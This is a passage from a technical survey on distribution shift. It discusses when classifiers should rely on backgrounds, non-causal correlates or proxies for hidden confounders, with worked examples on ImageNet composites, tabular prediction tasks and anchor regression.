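This second comparison probably understates how much a background helps, because an object's own background can carry more information than another one from the same class. A shark's own background shows deep sea, for example, while another background from the class "fish" might show a fisherman's hands. Giving up the background in real photographs probably lowers performance by between 1.8 and 13 points. The general theory of removal allows for both parts of this loss, the missing information and the damage from the method of removal.

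Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst case. For 87.5% of the foregrounds, they found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. The most misleading insect backgrounds fooled the network on up to 52% of the non-insect foregrounds. These results matter if somebody might choose the background to fool the network. They are much weaker evidence about accidental mismatches, since the search could try many backgrounds and needed only one to succeed.

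Among networks trained on all of ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to be better both at classifying backgrounds alone and at resisting misleading backgrounds. The least accurate of the five, a small MobileNet, classified 15.7% of backgrounds correctly and lost 13.6 percentage points of accuracy when random backgrounds replaced matching ones. The most accurate classified 20.6% correctly and lost 7.8 points. Using a background is thus different from depending on it, as the kitchen example would suggest, because a network that recognizes the object well can learn what the background indicates and still classify the object correctly when the background is misleading.

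### From related to unrelated backgrounds

A background can be slightly or wildly wrong for an object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built the ImageNet-OOC1k dataset to measure the difference and tested 35 networks on it. They erased the main object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with image-editing software, and pasted cut-out objects from 918 classes into 260 of the resulting scenes, producing almost 954,000 composite images.

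The researchers took their measure of relatedness from ten trained classifiers. A classifier has a list of weights for each class, and classes with similar weights, such as two kinds of bird, tend to be alike. For each pair of classes, they calculated one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, then put the results from the ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. The distance between an object and a background is the distance between the object's class and the class of the object originally photographed against that background.

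Networks could sometimes identify an object from its background alone. When shown scenes with the object missing, six representative networks named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

The networks' accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower on objects shown alone, against black, white or random noise, than on the original photographs. Davenport's viewers, by contrast, did best with isolated objects. Part of the networks' loss may therefore have come from the cut-outs looking unlike anything in their training data, rather than from the missing context.

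In the composites, all 35 networks became less accurate as object and background grew less related, including CLIP, which learned from captions as well as images. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairings than for the most related, with an average drop of 14.5. None of the networks is more recent than 2023, so the result may not carry over to newer and larger models.

Pasting can't explain this decline as simply as it explains the drop for objects alone. Every composite is a pasted image, so pasting would have to harm recognition more in unrelated pairs. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties, including the object's size and position, and found that they hardly changed with distance. Adjusting for size, position and the difficulty of each cut-out and background reduced the average decline to 9.9 points. Allowing for jumps in colour and brightness at the object's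 edge made almost no further difference. The researchers could not separate relatedness from how well a particular object suits a particular scene visually. For example, a fish photographed underwater has the wrong light for a desert.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. It held when Bersch and colleagues took distances from three other networks, which had first learned from images without labels. But when they measured distance by the wording of class names, by a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts, or by how similar example images looked, accuracy no longer fell steadily and often rose again at the largest distances. "Less related" here means less alike in the features that classifiers use to tell classes apart, which need not match a person's idea of what belongs where.

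### Backgrounds with the opposite pattern

The decline is an average over backgrounds. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance, and for 25 of those the trend was strong. Most of the backgrounds with a strong decline were natural scenes, while roads, rooms and other human settings were more likely to show little decline or a rise. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about which objects will appear. Open sea goes with a limited set of objects, but almost anything can turn up on a table. In Bayesian terms, a table gives similar odds to many objects, so it is unlikely to mislead the viewer much.

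That would explain a flat line better than a rising one. Palmer's results suggest a possible reason for the rise. His students had more trouble with a mailbox that looked like a loaf than with a drum. An object from a class close to the background's own may be easy to mistake for what the scene suggests, while a very different object stands out. If the scene also raises few expectations, standing out could help recognition more than being out of place hurts it. Bersch and colleagues did not test this idea and consider the cause unknown.

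A vision transformer, one type of network, divides an image into patches and combines them into a single answer. In some of its wrong answers, many patches had pointed to the right object. The right class was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes switched to the second-best answer corrected 4,277 of them and made 456 correct answers wrong, raising overall accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers chose the rule on the same 75,000 images, so the gain on new images may be smaller. Still, in these cases the network had evidence of the object and gave it too little weight against the background, which suggests that better weighting could help without removing the background.

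### Animals in unfamiliar places

Evidence against relying on backgrounds comes from camera-trap photographs as well as pasted images. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, 2018) used pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and photograph passing animals. Networks recognized animals well in new pictures from the cameras they had trained on, but much less well in pictures from other locations. Xiao and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that accuracy drops considerably when backgrounds differ from those in training.

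A fixed camera photographs the same log thousands of times. If most of the animals that walk past it are raccoons, a network can learn to associate the log with raccoons. That link is useful only at this camera, much like the metal tokens on the chest X-rays. A link between ducks and water will hold at most lakes because it comes from how ducks live. Both are correlations between an animal and a background, so training on a few cameras does little to make a network favor the second. More cameras would help, since no single log would then appear in a large share of the pictures.

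The drop in accuracy at new locations may partly reflect differences in light, species mix and camera height, as well as reliance on backgrounds. But anyone who deploys such a network at a new site faces all of these changes together, so high accuracy at the old cameras would overstate how well it will do there.

Camera traps also show why the Bayesian argument for context needs care. Animals in these pictures are often distant, poorly lit or half hidden, which is when context is most useful. A network will therefore rely most on the background in these pictures, even if the link between background and animal no longer holds at the new site.

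### Features to use in some situations only

*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should stop classifying features as good or bad for all situations. Its main example is a self-driving car that can see how fast the car in the next lane is moving. The self-driving car should keep going when the other car brakes to turn left, and should not follow it through a red light. But at a pedestrian crossing, the other car's braking may be the only sign of a pedestrian it hides from view. Always using or always ignoring the other car's speed would therefore be dangerous in some of these cases.

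Methods such as invariant risk minimization look for one relation that holds everywhere, so they would tend to discard the neighbour's speed. Ghosal and colleagues instead want a predictor $f$ that keeps the following quantity low:

$$\max_{k,\,c}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{k,c}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the situation, such as a clear or a blurred photograph, and $k$ is a group of cases within it, such as water birds on land. The quantity is the average error in the worst combination of the two. Their method works in three steps:

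1. People mark which features a good predictor should use, for a small share of the training cases.
2. A first model learns to predict these marks and fills them in for the other cases.
3. A second model learns the task itself, with the features marked as unreliable blanked out or replaced by random values.

In use, the first model selects the features for each new case and the second makes the prediction.

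One test used photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto water and land scenes, with 5% of the birds blurred and cropped. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 67%. A method that concentrates on the group with the highest error, but doesn't distinguish blurred birds from clear ones, did worse, at 60%. It reached 73% when every training image was labelled as blurred or clear. The researchers' own method needed these labels for only 10% of the images and reached a similar accuracy, 72.8%.

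The new method had a clearer lead in a simulation where a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The model learned by imitating an expert. Including the previous action as an input can hurt performance, because the model may simply repeat that action. But in part of the valley, noise hid the car's speed, and there the previous action helped show which way the car was heading. Average scores, where closer to zero is better, were −194 with the previous action always available, −170 without it and −140 with the new method.

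The third test used real traffic data from Waymo, in which people had marked the road users that a driver would ignore. Ghosal and colleagues deleted those road users from the test scenes and measured how well models predicted the self-driving car's path. Their method reduced the average error by about 5%, from 0.817 to 0.774. A model does better on this test if it ignores irrelevant road users, but the test doesn't measure whether the model would react when a braking car is the only sign of a pedestrian, which was the reason for keeping the feature.

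The experiments support the basic argument, since choosing by situation whether to use a feature worked better than always or never using it. The method needs an annotator who knows when each feature is reliable. An annotator who sees that a bird is blurred may reasonably mark the background as worth using, but cannot tell from the photograph whether birds at the next lake keep to the same surroundings. Switching between two models according to their confidence would avoid the need for marking, though confidence can also mislead.

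## Causal features against all features in new domains

Nastl and Hardt tested whether predictors restricted to causal features carry over better to new places and groups of people. They used tables, which are easier than photographs to split into causes and non-causes because researchers can keep or drop each named column. In all 16 prediction tasks, models with all the available features were at least as accurate in the new domain as models with only causal features, within the margin of error.

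### The 16 tasks

The data come from surveys, hospital records, US colleges and an online learning tool. The targets include whether a worker earns at least $56,000, whether a person voted, and whether a patient in intensive care dies in hospital. Each task reserves some domains for testing. For example, the income models are trained on eight regions of the United States and tested on New England, and the diabetes models are trained on white survey respondents and tested on respondents of other races.

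Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and, for intensive care, a doctor's advice. They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue. The *arguably causal* set contains all of these, plus features that the target may also affect and features that plausibly affect the target. They called a feature *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue. The rest had no obvious direct causal link to the target. Their 25 diabetes features divide as follows.

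| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal only | 13 | Body mass index, income, exercise, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, past stroke, health insurance |
| Other | 2 | State, survey year |

Marital status is in the top row because research links marital stress to diabetes. None of the 25 features records age, which strongly affects diabetes risk, so even the larger causal set lacks an important cause.

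For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt tried 12 training methods, or 23 if the task had several training domains. They tested 50 settings of each method and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. They then compared the feature sets by the best test accuracy that any method achieved. Choosing the best method by its test results makes every set look a little better than it would in use. Nastl and Hardt also included the best results from TableShift, the benchmark that supplied 14 of the tasks. This presumably added a candidate only for the full set, since TableShift does not classify features as causal or non-causal, but one more candidate is unlikely to explain a pattern across 16 tasks.

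### What happened in the new domains

The *shift gap* is the drop in accuracy between the training domains and the new one. It was also significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller gap only for hospital deaths, where the model predicted that everyone would survive.

In the five tasks with anti-causal features, models that used only these features did no better in the training domains than always giving the more common answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding anti-causal features to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but causal graphs can explain it. A symptom's relationship to a disease can change between domains, yet stay the same once the causes of the disease are taken into account.

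To check whether some other selection would beat the full set, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Only one task had subsets that clearly did better, which was predicting whether a student will solve a problem at the first attempt. Every subset that beat the full set left out the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding, even though this feature is one of the clearest causes in the study. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the ten test schools, so the models may have had too little data on the skills that mattered in the test.

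### Which features made the difference

These results are strong evidence against using only near-certain causes in data like these. They are weaker evidence that clearly non-causal features help, because the causal sets were so small. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal-only models did little more than predict the more common outcome. For deaths in intensive care, the data have 7,491 features, but the causal set has only five (age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight), none of which measures how ill the patient is.

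Some of the differences are also tiny. In the diabetes task, accuracy in the new domain ranged from about 82.5% to 83.5%, and a model that predicts nobody has diabetes scores near the bottom of that range. Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy for people with the condition and the accuracy for people without it. The ranking held, but even the best diabetes models reached only about 56%, against 50% for guessing.

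*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives separate figures for the two steps from causal features to all features. It uses eight of the tasks and the same sorting of features. The table shows average accuracy in the new domains. XGBoost combines many decision trees. Group DRO trains a network to reduce error on the group where its error is highest, and V-REx penalizes differences in error between training domains.

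| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| Group DRO | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| V-REx | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

XGBoost gained 7.1 points in total, 6.8 from adding the arguably causal features and 0.3 from then adding the rest. This is partly because the first step added 105 features across the eight tasks and the second added 37, but the first step also gained about nine times as much per feature. Three of the five methods lost accuracy in the second step. For the ordinary neural network, adding the clearly non-causal features raised accuracy by 1.7 points in the training domains and lowered it by 0.6 in the new domains, as unstable features would. These figures are averages over five random settings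 of each method, without tuning, so a difference of half a point could easily be noise.

Nastl and Hardt provide better evidence for the clearly non-causal features by removing them one at a time. In six tasks, they found some features outside the causal and anti-causal groups whose removal significantly lowered accuracy in the new domain. Marital status, employer health insurance and the survey year helped to predict income. Political opinions helped to predict voting, state of residence helped to predict high blood pressure, and the hospital helped to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

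The labels are too uncertain, though, to separate causal from non-causal contributions exactly. Nastl and Hardt class the state a person lives in as a cause of receiving food stamps, an arguable cause of income and a non-cause of high blood pressure, although state policies and living conditions could affect all three. Their arguably causal set also includes vital signs that they describe as proxies for a patient's health. Some of the 6.8 points may therefore come from non-causal information. The two studies support the view that dropping every feature of uncertain status can hurt performance substantially, while dropping only the clearly non-causal ones makes little difference on average but hurts performance in some tasks.

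### Methods that search for causes

Sorting features by hand is slow, and several methods try to find stable or causal relations automatically. Nastl and Hardt tested five such methods, including IRM, on the eight tasks that had enough training domains. None of them beat ordinary methods that used the arguably causal features. In three tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models using hand-picked causal features.

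This could mean that IRM found much the same causes as the experts, or that it learned very little. Reddy and colleagues' results suggest that the second is sometimes true. In their separate comparison on five tasks, with each method tuned, the ordinary neural network averaged 80.9% accuracy in the new domains and IRM averaged 65.5%. On the income task, all five IRM runs had the same accuracy to two decimal places, 67.91% in the training domains and 60.20% in New England. A model that always gives the more common answer would get the same scores. IRM's scores were also constant on food stamps and unemployment, but varied widely between runs on diabetes. These results are a good reason not to choose IRM for such tables, but they don't test whether a well-trained model would benefit from a stable relation.

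Algorithms that try to identify the causes did no better. Nastl and Hardt could run invariant causal prediction (ICP) on six tasks. In four of them, no set of features passed its stability test. It returned no causes for voting and two for unemployment, one of which, whether the person had worked in the previous week, is an effect of being unemployed. Another algorithm identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, and a third identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

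ICP's rejections don't prove that the relations were very unstable. Nastl and Hardt ran ICP on their validation data, which for income covered 121,154 people. With that many people, a statistical test can reject a relation because of a difference between regions that is too small to affect predictions. A method that measured how much a relation varies, not only whether it varies, would have been more useful here.

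### Domains that affect the target directly

A causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error under arbitrary changes to the features, but only if the data include all the direct causes and nothing changes the target's own mechanism. Many of the 16 tasks break these conditions. The blood-pressure task trains on people who are underweight or of normal weight and tests on people who are overweight or obese. Body mass index defines the domains, so it isn't among the features. Being overweight raises blood pressure, so two people with the same recorded features have different risks in the two domains. A causal graph of this task would have an arrow directly from the domain to the target, and no set of features would make the target independent of the domain.

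Someone who favours causal predictors could fairly object that the theory doesn't guarantee their success in such a case. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but question how realistic its assumptions are. That question is more useful to someone building a predictor, who will rarely have data on every cause. They add that social scientists seldom expect effects to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

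### Shifts that are too mild

Even where the theory applies, causal features predict better only if the other features change enough. Nastl and Hardt simulated a target with causes, effects and features that share a hidden cause with it. They trained on 1,000 cases, then shifted one part of the system at a time by 0 to 10 units. The causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift was large and affected only the target's effects. The same is true in the skin-cancer example.

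Kostin and colleagues similarly conclude that, for linear models, causal knowledge is most useful when large changes in the mechanisms create large differences in error between candidate predictors. They add that a predictor built for the worst case may perform poorly in the particular domain where someone uses it, even if its features are stable.

In most of the 16 tasks, the training and test data come from the same survey or database. The people differ between domains, but the questions and recording methods are largely the same, so little would break the link between, say, diabetes and a reported stroke. Mild shifts are therefore a plausible explanation, though nobody has confirmed it for these data. Nastl and Hardt measured the shifts, but one of their measures ranges from 0.01 for childhood lead exposure to about 47 billion for length of stay in intensive care. These values probably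 depend more on the units and the number of features than on the severity of the shift.

### When reweighting leaves the best classifier unchanged

Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason why all features might do best. Suppose that each domain contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, so that

$$P_{\text{new}}(x,y)=w(x,y)\,P_{\text{train}}(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the features, $y$ is the target and every weight $w$ is positive. They state that the classifier with the lowest possible error in one domain then has the lowest possible error in every other. If so, the best strategy is to get as close as possible to the best classifier on all the features.

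This needs a further condition, because the weights may depend on the target. For a yes-or-no target, the odds in the new domain are

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(1\mid x)}{P_{\text{new}}(0\mid x)}=\frac{w(x,1)}{w(x,0)}\times\frac{P_{\text{train}}(1\mid x)}{P_{\text{train}}(0\mid x)} .$$

Suppose 60% of people with certain features have a disease, so the best guess for them is "sick". If sick people have half the weight of healthy ones in the new domain, the odds fall from 60:40 to 30:40. Only 43% of people with these features are now sick, so the best guess becomes "healthy", and the best classifier changes even though every weight is positive.

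The argument holds if the weights depend only on the features, because the ratio of weights is then 1. It also holds if the ratio varies but never changes which label is more likely. In both cases, the argument also requires training data that includes every kind of person in the new domain, and enough of it for a model to come close to the best classifier.

When the weights depend on features, including more of those features in the model helps. In the earlier example of two clinics with different age mixes, the change is a reweighting of $x$ only if the model includes age. In the blood-pressure task, the domains differ in body mass index, which the model doesn't have, so extra features help only as far as they carry information about it.

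### Features that stand in for a hidden cause

Reddy and colleagues explain the success of non-causal features by *hidden confounders*, unmeasured variables that affect both the features and the target. The state of the local economy, for example, affects what jobs people have and also whether they need food stamps. If $Z$ is the hidden variable, the relation that a model learns is an average over its possible values:

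$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_z P(z\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,z).$$

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues) uses this formula to explain why the usual assumptions about distribution shift fail here. When $Z$ changes between domains, $P(z \mid X)$ changes, which changes the relation between $X$ and $Y$ even if $X$ contains only causes of $Y$.

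The equations from Reddy and colleagues' simulations show how large the effect can be. The hidden confounder $U$ affects a feature $X$ and a target $Y$:

$$X=0.3U+\text{noise},\qquad Y=X-2U+\text{noise}.$$

The average of $U$ is −2 and 2 in the two training domains, and 0 and 4 in the two test domains. To simplify the arithmetic, let $U$ be constant within each domain, let the noise in $X$ have variance 1, and let $Y$ have no noise.

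Within each domain, $Y$ rises by 1 whenever $X$ rises by 1. But the averages of $X$ and $Y$ are −0.6 and 3.4 in the first training domain, and 0.6 and −3.4 in the second, so the domain with the higher average $X$ has a much lower average $Y$. In the pooled data, the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is $1-2.04=-1.04$ and the variance of $X$ is $1+0.36=1.36$, so ordinary regression finds a slope of −0.76. Statisticians call this reversal of the within-domain trend Simpson's paradox.

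Now add a proxy $W$ that equals $U$ plus noise of variance 1. Regression on the pooled data gives

$$\hat Y=0.55X-1.49W,$$

and the weight on $X$ is positive again. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Predictor | Training domains | New domain, $U=0$ | New domain, $U=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ only, fitted to the pooled data | 11.8 | 3.1 | 37.7 |
| $X$ only, with its true effect of 1 | 16 | 0 | 64 |
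| $X$ and the proxy | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

Even a model that uses the true effect of $X$ is off by 8 in every case at $U=4$, because the hidden cause $U$ has shifted. The model with the reversed slope does better there, since $X$ carries a little information about $U$. Using the proxy reduces the error far more than either model does.

The proxy $W$ helps only while its link to the hidden cause $U$ holds. At $U=0$, the model becomes worse than regression on $X$ alone if $W$ reads about half a unit too high. At $U=4$, where the hidden cause has moved a long way, $W$ would have to read about 5 units too high or 3 too low. A slightly unreliable proxy can therefore be worth keeping if the hidden cause is likely to change a lot.

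In simulations, Reddy and colleagues reduced the error by adding more proxies, up to 20. They also tried giving the model summary statistics for each domain, such as the average of $X$. This restored the upward slope but predicted less well than a proxy.

### How well the evidence supports hidden confounders

The explanation fits several of Nastl and Hardt's findings. State and survey year carry information about the economy, and both were among the non-causal features whose removal lowered accuracy. Hidden confounders would also explain why ICP so often found no stable set. Machlanski and colleagues found that the relation between income and supposed causes such as birthplace varied between regions, which is also consistent with hidden confounders. But the explanation doesn't cover the gains from anti-causal features, because Reddy and colleagues define their informative non-causal features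 as neither causes nor effects of the target. Those gains need a different explanation, such as the one from causal graphs.

Their direct evidence for hidden confounders in the real tables is weak. They asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest confounders for each dataset, and it named plausible ones, but its suggestions don't measure confounding in the data. They also used *mutual information*, written $I$, to estimate how much the features $X$, the target $Y$ and the domain $E$ reveal about one another. Their estimate of $I(Y;E\mid X)$ measures how far the relation between features and target differs across domains. For seven of the eight tasks it is between 1.88 and 2.13, above the limit of one bit for a yes-or-no target.

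The estimates also conflict with an exact identity:

$$I(Y;E)+I(X;E\mid Y)=I(X;E)+I(Y;E\mid X).$$

For food stamps, the other three estimates imply that the last term is about 0.05, not the published 2.12. The relation may still differ between domains, but these estimates can't show by how much. Even a correct estimate would not identify the reason for a difference, since a domain can affect the target directly without any hidden confounder.

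The same identity limits the paper's theorem that, under hidden confounding, a predictor should learn relations specific to each domain. When the features cause the target, the proof assumes that $I(X;E\mid Y)$ is at least as large as $I(X;E)$, and that $I(Y;E\mid X)$ is no larger than $I(Y;E)$. But by the identity, $I(X;E\mid Y) - I(X;E) = I(Y;E\mid X) - I(Y;E)$, so both differences must be zero. The proof for the opposite causal direction has the same problem, so the theorem covers only a special case. The example with $U$, $X$ and $W$ doesn't depend on the theorem. The 2026 conference version of *When Shift Happens* still attributes the success of non-causal features to hidden confounding.

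### Changes that the 16 tasks leave out

Nastl and Hardt themselves name two clinical problems where causal knowledge may help a predictor work in new domains. One is the pneumonia case, where acting on the predictions would have changed the outcomes.

In 2019, Nestor and colleagues trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and tested them on later years. The hospital changed its clinical information system in 2008, which altered how staff recorded measurements, and models that used the raw columns became much less accurate. Models remained accurate if experts had first grouped the columns into clinical concepts, so that columns that recorded the same bodily quantity counted as one feature.

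Nastl and Hardt say that this could count as support for causal modelling if the clinical concepts reflect causal relationships. It is at least as good an argument for stable measurement, because the experts combined columns that meant the same thing and did not need to remove the effects of an illness or the proxies for it. Two of the 16 tasks use the same database but split patients by insurance type instead of by year, so they don't test what happens when the recording system changes.

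Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results for causal methods on images, including the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita. Few features in the survey tables are as unreliable as the background at a single camera. Their results on these tables support starting with all the features when the new data come from the same questionnaire or recording system, but are a poor guide for a hospital about to replace its software, which should first find out which columns will change meaning.

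## Setting how much weight a correlate gets when the shift is unknown

A hospital about to replace its software can ask the supplier which columns will change, but often nobody can tell whether a correlate's link to the target will change once the predictor is in use, or by how much. The predictor's builder still has to choose a weight for the correlate, and the best weight depends on which errors they most want to avoid.

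### Four criteria

Let $R_e(f)$ be the error of predictor $f$ in domain $e$. The *average* criterion picks the predictor with the lowest expected error over the domains the predictor is likely to meet, so using it requires a probability for each kind of domain. Ordinary training on pooled data follows this criterion if the training domains are a fair sample of the future ones. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note that the earliest work on predicting in unseen domains used this criterion, but they object that a predictor with a low average error can still do badly in a large share of domains.

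The *worst-case* criterion picks the predictor whose largest error over all possible domains is smallest:

$$\min_f\,\max_e\, R_e(f).$$

Minimizing the worst-case error across possible domains requires a description of what may change, but no probabilities for those changes. Arjovsky and colleagues use this criterion to motivate invariant risk minimization. If domains may differ in any way, the problem has no useful solution, so the criterion's defenders usually assume that the mechanism generating the target stays the same.

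A third criterion is the worst error over shifts of *bounded* size. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues defend it in *Anchor regression* (2018), arguing that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large. Using this criterion requires a rough idea of which variables will shift and how far.

Eastwood and colleagues propose *quantile risk minimization*, which looks for the lowest error level $t$ that a predictor stays within in a chosen share $\alpha$ of domains:

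$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the predictor may do arbitrarily badly in one domain out of ten. Setting $\alpha = 1$ makes the criterion the worst case over domains that have some chance of occurring. The criterion assumes that training and future domains are independent draws from the same source.

### The coloured digits under each criterion

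In the coloured-digits example, the full model follows colour. It scores 90% if colour keeps its link to the label and 10% if the link reverses, while shape alone scores 75% either way. If a reversal has probability $q$, the full model's average accuracy is

$$0.9(1-q)+0.1q = 0.9-0.8q,$$

which exceeds 0.75 as long as $q$ is below 18.75%.

The worst-case criterion selects shape for any $q$ above zero. The bounded criterion selects colour if colour's agreement with the label can't fall below 75%. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the quantile criterion selects colour if $q$ is at most 10%.

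A quantile does not depend on how bad the remaining domains are. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a 40% chance of reversal, a predictor chosen by quantile would still use colour, although its average accuracy would be only 58%. An alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average error in the worst share of cases. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) combines CVaR with anchor regression, which is described below.

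These comparisons treat every mistake alike. Suppose a mistake after a reversal costs $c$ times as much as one before it, perhaps because so many mistakes at once overwhelm the people who correct them. The full model is then cheaper on average when

$$0.1(1-q)+0.9cq \;<\; 0.25(1-q)+0.25cq, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q<\frac{3}{3+13c}.$$

With $c = 5$, the threshold falls from 18.75% to 4.4%.

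Unequal penalties for the two kinds of mistake can raise the threshold instead. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and the penalty is five units for answering "low" for a "high" image and one unit for the opposite mistake. A shape-only model should then answer "high" every time, because even an image whose shape looks low has a 25% chance of being labelled "high". Its expected penalty is 50 units per 100 images. A full model built for these penalties answers "low" only when shape and colour both indicate "low", and its expected penalty is 22.5 units if the colour correlation holds and 102.5 if it reverses. The full model has the lower expected penalty up to a $q$ of about 34%. If the larger penalty is less than three times the smaller one, neither model changes its answers and the threshold stays at 18.75%.

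### A weight between zero and full

When shape and colour conflict, a classifier has to follow one or the other. With a numerical target, a correlate can get any weight in between. Let

$$Y = X_1 + u, \qquad X_2 = Y + n + d,$$

where $X_1$, $u$ and $n$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_2$ is an effect of the target, and $d$ is an independent shift, such as a change in how an instrument is calibrated. It is zero in training and has mean square $s^2$ in use.

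The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals $u + n + d$, a noisy reading of the part of $Y$ that $X_1$ doesn't explain. A predictor that adds $w$ times this difference to $X_1$ has a mean squared error of

$$(1-w)^2 + w^2(1+s^2).$$

Using $X_1$ alone means $w = 0$ and an error of 1. The best weight in training is 1/2, which gives an error of $1/2 + s^2/4$ in use, so the full model wins while $s^2$ is below 2. But if the builder knows $s^2$, or knows only that it can't exceed some bound, the best choice is

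$$w=\frac{1}{2+s^2},\qquad\text{with error}\quad\frac{1+s^2}{2+s^2}.$$

For $s^2 = 2$ the weight is 1/4 and the error is 0.75, compared with 1 for both the full and the restricted model. For $s^2 = 8$ the weight is 1/10 and the error is 0.9. The weight shrinks as the bound grows and reaches zero only if the shift is unbounded.

Pfister and colleagues' formula for the weight under ordinary regression on pooled data, $1/(2+V)$, has the same form, where $V$ is the variance of past shifts. So ordinary regression gives the correlate the right weight without adjustment if future shifts are as large as past ones.

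The criteria can give very different weights for the same expectations about future shifts. Suppose 90% of future domains have no shift, and in the other 10% the effect is shifted up or down by 4 units, so $d^2 = 16$.

| Criterion | Weight $w$ | Error without the shift | Error with the shift | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1.83 | 0.72 |
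| Worst case, shifts up to 4 units | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Worst case, unlimited shifts | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.90 to 0.95 would make the quantile criterion cover the shifted domains and cut the correlate's weight from 0.50 to 0.06. A change this large is a good reason to try several values of $\alpha$ before relying on one.

### Why causal predictors are best in the worst case

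The last row of the table is a special case of a theorem that Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. It concerns a set $S$ of features that meets three conditions:

1. The distribution of the target given $S$ is the same in all training domains.
2. It is also the same in the new domain.
3. The target is a weighted sum of the features in $S$ plus independent noise, and the noise has the same distribution in every domain.

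Then no linear predictor, whatever features it uses, has a smaller worst-case squared error than the one fitted to $S$ alone. The worst case covers every new domain that meets the second condition and a technical restriction on the distributions. The paper also gives a nonlinear version.

The predictor fitted to $S$ has the same error in all these domains, equal to the variance of the noise. In one of the domains, every feature outside $S$ is random and unrelated to the target, so no predictor can do better there than the one fitted to $S$. Therefore, no predictor can have a lower worst-case error.

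The direct causes of the target form such a set if the data include all of them, no hidden variable affects both them and the target, and nothing changes the target's own mechanism. Training data can't confirm that there is no such hidden variable, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful result about new domains is possible without an assumption of this kind.

A larger set can also meet the conditions, as the causes and the stable symptom $X_4$ do together in the skin-cancer example. The causes alone are the single best choice when everything else can change without limit. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits this uniqueness result to Nicolai Meinshausen, for linear models and interventions of any strength on all variables except the target. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) gives a similar condition for linear models, that the changes create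 unlimited variation in every direction.

Hidden common causes of the features and target make the result harder to apply. According to *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020), a predictor that uses the features' true effects is still minimax if at least one of the possible changes removes the confounding they create.

A feature can be unsafe to rely on even when its mechanism is known to be stable. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) describes a case with three binary variables, where a stable feature depends on both the target and a second feature that shifts. A predictor that makes full use of the stable mechanism can have a larger squared error than one that ignores both features and always predicts the target's average.

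Dropping a correlate can also be best on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a feature that the target affects with a strength that varies at random between domains. If the average strength is zero, regression on all the features never has a lower expected error in a new domain than regression on the causes alone. If the average is not zero, regression on the causes has the lower expected error once the strength varies enough. A few training domains may by chance show a strong link in one direction, and regression on all the features then relies on a link that is unlikely to hold in the next domain.

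### Anchor regression

Anchor regression finds a weight between these extremes from the differences among the training domains. The *anchor* is a variable that records where the differences come from, such as the hospital or the date. It is needed only in training. When the anchor is simply the domain, the method chooses the weights $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_{e}\left[\,\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i^{\top}b)^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\right],$$

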